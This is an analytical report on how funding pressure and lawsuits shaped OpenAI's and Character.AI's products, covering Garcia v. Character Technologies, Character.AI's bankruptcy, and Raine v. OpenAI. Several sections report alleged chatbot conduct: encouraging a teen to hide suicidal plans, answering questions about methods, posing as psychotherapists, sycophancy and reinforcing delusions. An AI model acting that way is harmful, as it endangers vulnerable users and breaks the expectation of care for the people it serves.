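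The short gaps between OpenAI's releases are weaker evidence of hurried testing than they appear, because staff work on several versions at a time, as Simo told Axios. If three teams each spend twelve weeks preparing a model and start four weeks apart, the company can launch a model every four weeks without shortening anyone's work. Judging whether GPT-5.2's testing was rushed would require knowing how long the safety staff had with a nearly finished version, and neither Simo nor the reporters gave that figure. The several weeks she mentioned were for business customers, who were checking whether the model was good at their work and had little reason to look for its effect on a distressed teenager.

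### From computing contracts to launch dates

The payments a company has already promised to make can pressure it to launch a product, so investors rarely need to ask for a launch on a particular day.

In the summer and fall of 2025, OpenAI signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of data centers, chips and other infrastructure. Altman did not dispute that figure in an interview covered by Benzinga, but said the spending would take place "over a very long period of time". A document that OpenAI gave investors in 2026 reportedly put its computing commitments at about $665 billion through 2030, which averages $133 billion a year over five years.

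In August 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year, and Anthropic's at $65 billion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. OpenAI's revenue has been growing fast. In late 2025 the company expected nearly $10 billion from ChatGPT for the whole year. But it still has to cover a very large gap with investors' money until sales catch up. Its March 2026 funding round drew $122 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That would pay for about 11 months of computing at the average rate, though the real payments probably start lower and rise.

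A hypothetical example shows how such a gap can affect the people who test a model. A lab must pay $10 billion for computing in January and plans to raise the money from investors the previous October. It has told them to expect 20 percent more users by September, and it is relying on a new model, due in July, for half of that growth. In June the safety team asks for two more months. If the managers agree, the model will arrive in September and the lab will miss its target before it meets investors. They may then offer less money or demand a larger share of the company in return. The managers know the delay could have these effects, even though no investor has mentioned testing.

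The evidence for OpenAI is better at the start of this chain than at the end:

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI owes large sums for computing | The investor document and the deals of 2025 | Documented, although the totals come from press reports |
| It needs investors and fast growth to pay them | Its funding rounds and its goal of breaking even by 2030 | Documented |
| It sets growth targets and worries when it misses them | Unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal | Reported |
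| Missed targets make money harder to raise | OpenAI raised less than it wanted in fall 2026, but AI shares were falling generally | Inferred |
| The need to hit targets moves launch dates | One source's account of o1, and the timing of GPT-5.2 | Mostly inferred |

The third step rests on a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI missed its goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It then missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026, as Anthropic won over programmers and businesses. Some people inside the company feared that it would struggle to pay for its infrastructure. The code red can also be read as an attempt to reach the user goal, since Altman declared it in the last month before the deadline.

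The last step matters most for safety, but the evidence for it is thin. The clearest example is still the source who told Fortune that Altman wanted o1 out quickly in 2024 to impress investors. With GPT-5.2, the reporting points to pressure from Google. The two pressures are hard to separate in practice. Schechner and colleagues wrote that if rivals kept taking market share, OpenAI might be unable to pay for its computing contracts. A competitor's success is more dangerous to a company with large fixed bills than to one that can cut its spending. Unlike Google, OpenAI could not pay for its AI with profits from other businesses.

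The same pressure shaped what OpenAI built. According to *High-wire act*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times report, OpenAI executives reviewed the company's projects in 2026 and chose to invest in Codex, a coding tool they could sell to businesses, and in advertising inside ChatGPT. Simo called the need to catch up with Anthropic another "code red".

### The stock market listing

Selling shares to the public would give OpenAI another way to raise money. The company filed for a listing days before the states' subpoena in June 2026, according to eWeek, but has not yet gone public. Altman told employees that he had filed to keep the option of moving sooner and expected a listing "within the next year", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*.

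One of the two explanations for the wait is price. In June, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder, OpenAI's advisers told Altman that he could take the company public in 2027 at a valuation of $1 trillion or sooner at a lower one, and he called anything below a trillion a "nonstarter". The advisers were also worried by SpaceX, whose shares had dropped from a high of $202 to $153 within weeks of its record listing.

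Altman gave the second explanation in September, when he ruled out a listing in 2026. He said that OpenAI had a lot to do to meet "this moment of what is going to be required for safety and alignment" and that going public at such a time would be ill-advised (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

OpenAI's fundraising since then fits the first explanation better. In September the company was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had lowered those figures to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, after some investors cut their commitments during a fall in AI shares (Dina, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, 2026). It had secured about $11 billion by then, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Anthropic had already gone public by December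 1. On that date OpenAI's round was still open and the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), which gives no source for this timetable.

### Whether investors can favor caution

Investors do not always want speed, because a scandal can destroy the value of their shares. A company preparing for a listing has particular reason to avoid one. Altman's remarks in September fit this view, as does his statement to TIME, quoted by eWeek, that getting AI safety right matters more than any company's momentum. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) also connected the IPO delay to concern about safety. But OpenAI could postpone a share sale without postponing a model. Altman also told staff there might be good reasons to remain private while AI changes quickly,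 which suggests that he expects public shareholders to make his decisions harder.

Some OpenAI shareholders questioned whether Altman should lead the company through its planned listing, according to The Decoder's *Some OpenAI shareholders reportedly question whether Altman can steer the company*. Their main concern was his private investments. He had reportedly asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a fusion company in which he is a major shareholder. This conflict of interest put the investors' own money at risk. Investors also reportedly objected to adult mode, which is more closely related to user harm.

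The lawsuits have had less visible effect on investors. OpenAI's 2026 investor document reportedly disclosed at least 14 suits over harm to users. The company considered the suits important enough to mention, but businesses also list risks because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue over losses. Investors committed $122 billion in the March round, months after the first of these cases became public. When they became more hesitant in the fall, reports attributed this to doubts about the returns on data centers.

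Their calm is easier to understand when the possible payouts are compared with OpenAI's computing commitments. If each of the 14 suits cost the company $50 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be $700 million, or about half a percent of its commitments for an average year. The sum would become serious if there were many more cases. A support group told the Wall Street Journal in late 2025 that it had collected 250, most of them involving ChatGPT. At $50 million each, these would cost $12.5 billion. A court order to change the product, or a loss of trust that drove away subscribers, could cost more than any of these payments.

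Investors also have less reason to favor caution because the gains from a release come sooner than the legal costs. A successful launch raises the number of users within weeks, in time for the next funding round. The Raine family sued 15 months after the launch of GPT-4o, and a suit can take years to reach a verdict. An investor who hopes to sell shares at a listing in 2027 may do so before the cost of a hurried release is known. Investors who plan to hold their shares longer have more to lose and are the most likely to support a delay.

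## Character.AI and the end of open-ended chat for minors

OpenAI's investors could treat its lawsuits as a small cost, but Character.AI is a much smaller company. It stopped offering open-ended chat, its main product, to teenagers in late 2025 after several families sued, and it filed for bankruptcy a year later. Character.AI is not a frontier lab, but one of those suits led a US court to consider for the first time whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech and whether a chatbot app is a product.

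### An app built for companionship

Character.AI offers chatbots, called "characters", that imitate fictional people or celebrities. Users can also create their own (Milne, case summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). Some people treat a character as a friend or a romantic partner. The company earns money from subscriptions and, since mid-2025, from advertising. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, told a bankruptcy court in a sworn declaration that active users spend about two hours a day on the app on average (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*).

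Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021 and raised nearly $200 million, according to Creative Collaboration's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* (2025). Google rehired both men in August 2024 and holds a license to the company's technology.

The purpose of Character.AI's app helps explain why the company faced the first test in court. People use ChatGPT for many practical tasks, so OpenAI can argue that someone who relied on it as a therapist misused it. Character.AI has more difficulty making that argument because people ordinarily use its app for long, personal conversations, and a lonely teenager who spends hours talking to a character is using it much as its designers intended.

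### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court that October. She later told a Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a suicide (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). She testified that one chatbot presented itself as a romantic partner and, at another time, as a licensed psychotherapist. When her son wrote about suicidal thoughts, she said, the app neither urged him to talk to a person who could help nor alerted an adult.

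Garcia sued the company, its two founders, Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death, unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense) and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She alleged that Google knowingly helped develop the app.

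Garcia also accused the company of launching recklessly fast, citing a 2023 podcast in which Shazeer said he had wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". The remark is good evidence that speed mattered to him, but she would have needed internal records or testimony to prove that anyone at the company had warned of a danger to children or asked for more testing.

The public may never see some of the evidence families obtain. Garcia's lawyers read messages her son wrote shortly before his death, but she testified that she could not read them because the company had called them confidential trade secrets.

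### The argument over speech

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. Senior District Judge Anne Conway heard argument on April 28, 2025, as her *Order* records, and ruled on May 21.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment bars suits like Garcia's regardless of the medium. Its lawyers compared the case to earlier ones in which plaintiffs blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons and Dragons, Courthouse News reported. The company reasoned that a family cannot sue a developer over a character's words, just as it cannot sue a musician over the content of a song.

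Conway began by accepting that Character.AI could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*. The amendment protects people who receive speech as well as people who produce it, so the company did not have to argue that a chatbot has rights of its own.

The company still had to persuade Conway that the chatbot's output was speech. Garcia argued that expression requires intention, which a chatbot does not have. The company answered that its characters produce "pure speech" and that the court did not need to look for an intended message, according to the National Constitution Center. Conway found that the defendants had failed to explain why words "strung together" by a large language model, the kind of AI behind these chatbots, are speech. She was "not prepared"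 to hold "at this stage" that they are.

Conway decided only that Character.AI had not yet shown that the outputs are protected speech. The company could have raised the defense again later with a fuller argument and more evidence. Several accounts make the ruling sound broader than it was. Tech Justice Law, a group that campaigns for such cases, and Mealey's *Judge* (2025), a legal news report, both wrote that the outputs are not protected speech.

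Supporters of broad speech rights criticized Conway's reasoning. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called her analysis "cursory" and noted that courts had barred similar claims against other media for decades. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a commentary from the think tank AEI, also argued that she was wrong. Conway's positions are in some tension, since she recognized a right to receive the chatbots' speech while doubting that it was speech. But the comparison with a song is also imperfect, because Osbourne recorded the same words for every listener, while a chatbot writes its replies for one person and can keep writing after that person mentions suicide.

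### The argument over products

Character.AI also argued against the strict product liability claims on the grounds that its app was not a product. OpenAI has since made the same argument. Courts have generally hesitated to treat the ideas in a book, film or game as a product defect, because that would make publishers liable for what people learn from their works.

Conway separated the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. Garcia's complaint that the app admitted a 14-year-old without properly checking his age was about a design choice, like a parent's complaint about a medicine bottle without a childproof cap. If she had complained only that a romantic storyline was harmful, her complaint would have been about ideas.

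Some complaints are harder to classify as being about design or expression. A chatbot's sycophancy, for example, comes from its training, but users experience it only as words. If a court treats sycophancy as a design feature, plaintiffs can use product law against much of what a chatbot does. If the court treats it as expression, they can use product law mainly against features around the conversation, such as age checks, time limits and alerts to parents.

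Futurism reported that Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case proceed, including claims against Google. At this stage the judge could decide only that Google's alleged involvement would be enough to make it liable if Garcia proved it, although Mealey's reported that the involvement did make Google liable. A plaintiff suing over Gemini, Google's own chatbot, would not have to prove Google's involvement in another company's product, because Google designs and supplies Gemini itself.

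### What the court never decided

No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. Defendants in federal court usually can't appeal a ruling like Conway's until the case ends, so Character.AI asked for permission to appeal early on its users' right to receive information, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). In September 2025 the founders were still arguing that a Florida court had no authority over them personally.

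Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and other families in January 2026. Conway's ruling therefore remains an early decision by one trial judge, which other courts can follow or reject. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman expected the ruling to encourage more lawsuits but warned that such early victories might give plaintiffs false hope. The ruling probably strengthened the families' position in negotiations, because the company could no longer expect to end their cases without handing over documents.

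### From safety features to a ban

Around the time of the ruling, Character.AI said it had added suicide prevention resources and extra protections for children, Legal Reader reported. Teenagers could still have open-ended chats, in which they talk with a character about almost anything.

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit, according to Fortune (2025). Teenagers would still be able to make videos, stories and streams with characters. The company also introduced an age-assurance system meant to place users in the right age group.

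Adams later told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI had restricted minors' chats for several months, starting that October, before it eliminated them. The change may therefore have taken longer than the company first announced. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) argued in January that the ban applied only to users who reported that they were under 18. Without reliable age checks, a 15-year-old who enters a false birth date would keep the adult version.

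About one in ten American accounts belonged to a minor. In the bankruptcy case, a group of attorneys general counted 2.1 million such accounts among more than 21 million, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the count included only users who had declared an age under 18. The real share was probably higher because some children lie about their age. Accounts are also an imperfect measure of use, since many people open one and stop using it.

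### The cost of losing teenage users

The company has not disclosed what the ban cost it, but its finances suggest the direct loss was modest. Character.AI's revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. Advertising had brought in only about $0.5 million in July 2025, before the ban. If minors had produced a tenth of revenue, in line with their share of accounts, keeping them would have added about $0.6 million a month, while the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

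The loss would have been larger if teenagers used the app more than adults or attracted other users to it. Kentucky's complaint cited an outside statistics site's figure of more than 20 million monthly users for Character.AI, and nine months later Adams gave a figure of about 12 million. These figures come from different sources, but if both are accurate and measure the same thing, the company lost about 40 percent of its users, far more than the share of declared minors.

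### Why the company gave way

The timing suggests that Garcia's suit did not by itself lead Character.AI to ban open-ended chat for minors. The company kept the feature for a year after she filed the suit, and for five months after Conway refused to dismiss it. In mid-September 2025, lawyers filed three more complaints accusing the company and Google of harming teenagers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). On September 16, the second of the two filing days, Garcia testified in the Senate and asked Congress to require age checks and safety tests. The company announced the ban six weeks later.

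Regulators added to the pressure, partly as a result of the first lawsuit. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued and found possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The lawsuit also brought press coverage and made Garcia a prominent witness for new legislation. Counting lawsuits, regulators, possible laws and publicity as four separate causes would therefore understate the importance of her case.

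Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, said he had never seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Praise from an opponent is more credible than the company's own account of its motives would be. But Bergman could see only what the company did, and a company might take the same step out of concern for children or to limit its legal risk.

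Legal and political risk is still the best explanation for the change. Character.AI gave up a minority of its users, who probably brought in a small part of its income, in exchange for fewer new claims of the most damaging kind. Competition would have favored keeping teenagers, who could move to another app. If internal records showed that new safety tests had alarmed the company before September 2025, concern about safety would become a stronger explanation. Letters from investors or insurers demanding the change would instead point to the financial effects of the lawsuits.

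The company's size probably mattered too. A $50 million payment would be more than nine months of revenue for Character.AI, at its August 2026 rate, but less than half a day's revenue for OpenAI. A lawsuit can therefore push a small developer to drop a feature that a large one could afford to defend.

### Kentucky's suit

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its founders on January 8, 2026, the day after news of the families' settlements. It was the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The settlements did not prevent the suit, because a state attorney general sues on the public's behalf.

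Coleman alleges that Character.AI marketed the app as safe for young people while exposing them to manipulation, sexual content and material about self-harm. He also alleges that the company collected children's data without parental consent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the complaint describes chatbots modeled on characters from children's programs such as *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, and others that called themselves psychologists or doctors.

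Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each willful violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If the court found one violation for each of a hypothetical 10,000 children, the company would owe $20 million. If it counted every harmful conversation separately, the total could be many times larger.

In October 2026 Coleman's office made public some passages it had previously blacked out. They describe conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). One passage describes a user's March 2025 email to the company's help center reporting hostile replies, including one that urged suicide. The state says some of the users were children but does not give each user's age.

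These passages matter legally mainly because of their dates. Garcia had sued in October 2024, so Character.AI already knew that a family blamed its chatbots for a death. If the email is genuine, the company also received a direct warning about seven months before it announced the ban. But a few selected conversations among millions cannot show how often the chatbots behaved this way. Oberoi could not reproduce the behavior in 2026, although a journalist's brief test is weak evidence of how an earlier version of the app behaved.

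Character.AI has defended its record in general terms. In 2025 it said it cared "deeply" about its users' safety, and in December 2026, two months after the new passages appeared, it said it had upheld "high safety and privacy standards". Neither statement addresses the allegations about particular conversations.

### Bankruptcy and the future of the ban

On October 12, 2026, four days after Reuters reported on the new passages, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company told the court that high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits, and dealings with regulators had contributed.

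The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company's losses and revenue imply costs of $13 million to $14 million a month. Computing accounted for 45 percent of costs, which would be about $6 million a month, more than the company earned. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) also reported that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal costs. The lawsuits did more harm by discouraging investors, whose money the company needed to cover its monthly losses, than by adding legal costs.

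The bankruptcy also put the ban's future in doubt. In October, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. In December the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm formed weeks earlier, to buy the app for more than $32 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will receive no accounts or data of users under 18, and the sale needs the court's approval. Excluding those accounts keeps teenagers' existing conversations from the buyer, but it does not by itself stop the buyer from offering open-ended chat to minors again.

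## Raine v. OpenAI and the other ChatGPT injury cases

Character.AI settled with the families who sued it and stopped offering its main product to teenagers. OpenAI has fought the lawsuits against it and kept ChatGPT available to teenagers, with new safeguards. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four months after their son Adam died.

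### What the Raines allege

According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork. Within months he was writing to it about loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and by March 2025 he was averaging 3.7 hours a day on it. His parents allege that the chatbot presented itself as the only confidant who understood him, encouraged him to hide his intentions from his family, answered questions about methods and offered to help him write a farewell letter.

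The parents also say that OpenAI had enough information to step in well before Adam's death. Its automated moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but ChatGPT never ended a conversation. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal, because ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. But the moderation software missed at least one sign, giving the last image Adam uploaded a self-harm risk of zero.

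The Raines are suing several OpenAI companies, Sam Altman, and ten employees and ten investors whose names they do not yet know. Plaintiffs often include unnamed defendants so that they can add the names after discovery. The Raines allege that the investors pressed OpenAI to launch GPT-4o early, knowing that the company would have to cut its tests short. So far, the allegation adds no evidence that any investor influenced the launch date.

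The complaint contains seven claims. Four are for design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. The fifth is under California's Unfair Competition Law, partly on the theory that ChatGPT practiced psychotherapy without a license. The last two are a wrongful death claim for the parents' own losses and a survival claim for Adam's.

The parents are seeking damages and an injunction that would require OpenAI to verify users' ages, automatically end conversations about methods of self-harm, alert parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. The injunction could affect later releases more than damages would, because OpenAI would have to build the required features into every new version of ChatGPT.

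### The alleged changes to the rules on self-harm

When the parents first sued, their lawyers promised to prove that OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). On October 22, 2025, the parents amended their complaint to make the more serious accusation that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on self-harm to keep people talking to the chatbot. *News Alert* (2025), the plaintiffs' summary, describes the change as a move from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

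The accusation rests on documents that OpenAI published. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for certain kinds of content, including self-harm content, with an answer such as "I can't answer that". On May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, a longer statement of how its models should behave. There it told ChatGPT to give people in distress space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources. It also told ChatGPT not to "change or quit the conversation".

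OpenAI revised the Model Spec on February 12, 2025, two months before Adam died. The new version put suicide and self-harm under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations, not in its list of disallowed content.

The parents describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but it covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A teenager who writes that life feels meaningless is not necessarily asking for such content. The later versions kept a ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm. In one passage, the parents say that the 2024 rules required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that OpenAI had abolished refusal.

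The instruction to stay in the conversation was still a real change, and OpenAI could have had a good reason for it, since a person who gets only a flat refusal may not learn where to find help. But the instruction was dangerous if the model's safeguards weakened as a conversation grew longer. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" after many messages and that it had learned this over time. The claim of intentional misconduct becomes much stronger if internal records show that OpenAI knew this by February 2025, but the decision looks more like a mistake if OpenAI found out only after Adam's death.

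The parents must also connect the written rules to the replies Adam received. The Model Spec affects a model mainly through training, which can fail. Some of the worst alleged replies broke the rules in force at the time. For example, ChatGPT allegedly urged Adam to hide his intentions from his family, when the rules called for encouraging him to seek support. Those replies are better evidence that OpenAI trained or tested the model poorly than that it wanted ChatGPT to behave this way.

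The plaintiffs point to Adam's growing use of ChatGPT as evidence of the effect of the February change. They report that he had a few dozen chats a day in January, with self-harm language in 1.6 percent of them, and 300 a day in April, with such language in 17 percent. The timing fits their theory, but Adam's condition was getting worse over the same months, and a person in deeper distress may write more regardless of the rules. OpenAI could compare thousands of similar conversations from before and after February 12, which would be much better evidence than one user's history.

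None of the seven claims requires proof that OpenAI intended harm, so the new accusation matters mainly for punitive damages, which a jury can award in addition to compensation to punish a defendant. It also gives the Raines a way to win without proving what better tests would have found, because the length of the testing matters less if a jury decides that OpenAI knowingly removed a safeguard.

### OpenAI's defenses

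OpenAI answered on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed it was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Adam had told the chatbot that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before first using it.

Under California law, the parents must show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in Adam's death, meaning more than a trivial one. It need not be the only cause, so a previous illness does not defeat their case by itself. But conduct generally doesn't count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. OpenAI can use Adam's history to argue that he would have died regardless of its conduct, while the parents can reply that a vulnerable teenager was exactly the kind of user who needed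 the safeguards.

OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. He had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The referrals show that ChatGPT did more than encourage him, but they also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that its system could not recognize the danger. Their timing and what ChatGPT wrote next matter more than their number, because a referral does little good if the next reply answers a question about suicide methods.

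OpenAI's third argument, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, is that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm. The company's terms of use prohibited asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. Users under 18 also needed a parent's consent, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*.

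This is probably OpenAI's weakest defense. A manufacturer generally has to protect users against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI plainly expected conversations with suicidal people, since it had published instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to them. The defense would be stronger for any messages in which Adam deliberately got around a safeguard, because OpenAI could say it had anticipated the danger and built a protection that worked until he evaded it.

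OpenAI also invoked Section 230, which protects websites, and comparative fault, which would reduce an award by the share of blame a jury assigns to the user.

Each side accuses the other of presenting the chats misleadingly. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint contained "selective portions" that needed context, and that it had given the court the full transcripts under seal. In December it added that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. The full record should settle some factual disputes, such as when the referrals happened, but people who read it may still disagree about what caused Adam's death.

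### What a shortened test period can prove

The Raines put GPT-4o's shortened testing at the center of their case, but its legal value differs between their claims.

Evidence of a rushed release is most useful for a negligence claim, because a company that cuts planned tests to match a rival's release date may look careless. The Raines would benefit from a schedule showing how long OpenAI originally planned to test and which tests it dropped. OpenAI could reply with evidence that other developers tested for similar periods, or that outside red teamers had worked on early versions for two months.

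Under strict product liability, the length of testing matters much less, because a product can be defective after a year of tests or safe after a day of them. The test records could still help a plaintiff indirectly by showing that engineers had considered a safer design and found it practical. In a failure-to-warn claim, the fact that a cheap, obvious test would have revealed the problem is good evidence that OpenAI could have known of the danger.

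To win punitive damages, the parents would have to present clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not", that OpenAI consciously disregarded people's safety. Hurrying alone does not show this, but an email in which a safety researcher warned of this particular danger, followed by an order to launch anyway, might. A senior officer or manager must also have taken part in the conduct or approved it. Whether Altman or Mira Murati refused the safety teams more time may not matter for this requirement, since both held senior positions.

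The hardest thing for the Raines to prove is that more testing would have prevented Adam's death. He began using ChatGPT regularly about four months after GPT-4o's launch, so the model would have been available to him even if OpenAI had delayed the launch from May to August 2024. The delay would have helped him only if OpenAI had used the time to change the model.

The parents therefore have to establish a series of steps:

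1. With more time, OpenAI would have tested long conversations about self-harm.
2. Those tests would have exposed the dangerous behavior.
3. OpenAI would have fixed it, or held the model back until it could.
4. The fix would have survived the updates that OpenAI made before April 2025.
5. Safer replies would have prevented Adam's death.

If each step were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, all five together would be only about 33 percent likely, which is less than the parents need. Juries do not usually calculate this way, but the hypothetical example shows why OpenAI can concentrate on one or two weak steps instead of disproving the whole account.

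The first step is doubtful because the hurried tests dealt with catastrophic risks, not distressed users. The parents have a stronger argument that OpenAI chose the wrong tests, and results in the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025, support it. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on instructions for self-harm when each test was a single question, but 73.5 percent when the tests ran over several exchanges.

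These figures show that OpenAI could measure the weakness once it looked for it, which supports the second step. They are less informative about 2024, because OpenAI may not yet have built such a test, and the newer one may have contained harder questions as well as longer conversations. Still, testing over several exchanges does not require a scientific breakthrough, and long conversations were an ordinary use of ChatGPT. A jury could reasonably conclude that a careful developer would have run such a test.

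The third step depends on how OpenAI would have responded to a warning. In April 2025, it launched a sycophantic update even though some expert testers were uneasy about it. This suggests that a vague warning might not have been enough, but a score of 73.5 percent on self-harm would have been far harder to ignore.

### Twelve cases in one court

On November 6, 2025, plaintiffs filed seven more suits in California, claiming that ChatGPT had driven people, some with no earlier mental health problems, to suicide and harmful delusions (Fortune, 2025). Four of the suits concern deaths, and the other three come from people who survived. OpenAI's argument about prior illness is harder to use against a plaintiff who had none.

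The lawyers behind these suits soon asked for coordination with the Raine case. They argued that all eight cases involved the same defendants and the same version of the same product, and they expected OpenAI to raise the same defenses. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) and added four newer cases. The coordinated California proceeding is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* and usually called JCCP 5431. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases after the hearing, but Murphy's written order lists 12. He left out a thirteenth because he had no proof that its lawyers had given proper notice.

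OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. Their case was the oldest of the 12, and Murphy's order paused it along with the others until a new judge took over. During the pause, neither side could file discovery motions, but they still had to discuss unresolved requests for documents. The pause delayed the Raines' case, but coordination could help all the families. If one of them obtains OpenAI's records of the GPT-4o launch, or Murati's testimony about it, the others can probably use the same evidence. Each family would still have to prove what caused its own loss.

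The case has moved slowly since. In August 2026, six months after Murphy's order, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By then Microsoft was also a defendant, because the Raines' law firm had named it in a December 2025 suit over the killing of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut (Edelson PC, 2026).

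Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, after hundreds of hours of conversation with GPT-4o that allegedly reinforced his belief that family and friends were trying to kill him. Adams's estate is suing over her death in the coordinated state proceeding, and Soelberg's estate is suing over his death in a federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*.

OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because of the state case. He refused on April 13, 2026, and wrote that the company's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" on when federal courts must give way, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was procedural, and Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or had contributed to either death.

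Seeborg also gave a reason that could matter in later cases, which is that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew about, and OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and about violence toward others. A document proving that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could worsen suicidal thoughts would therefore help the Raines and perhaps Soelberg's estate, but it might help the estate of the woman he killed much less. Because of the ruling, OpenAI must also defend itself over the same events in two courts, which may reach different conclusions.

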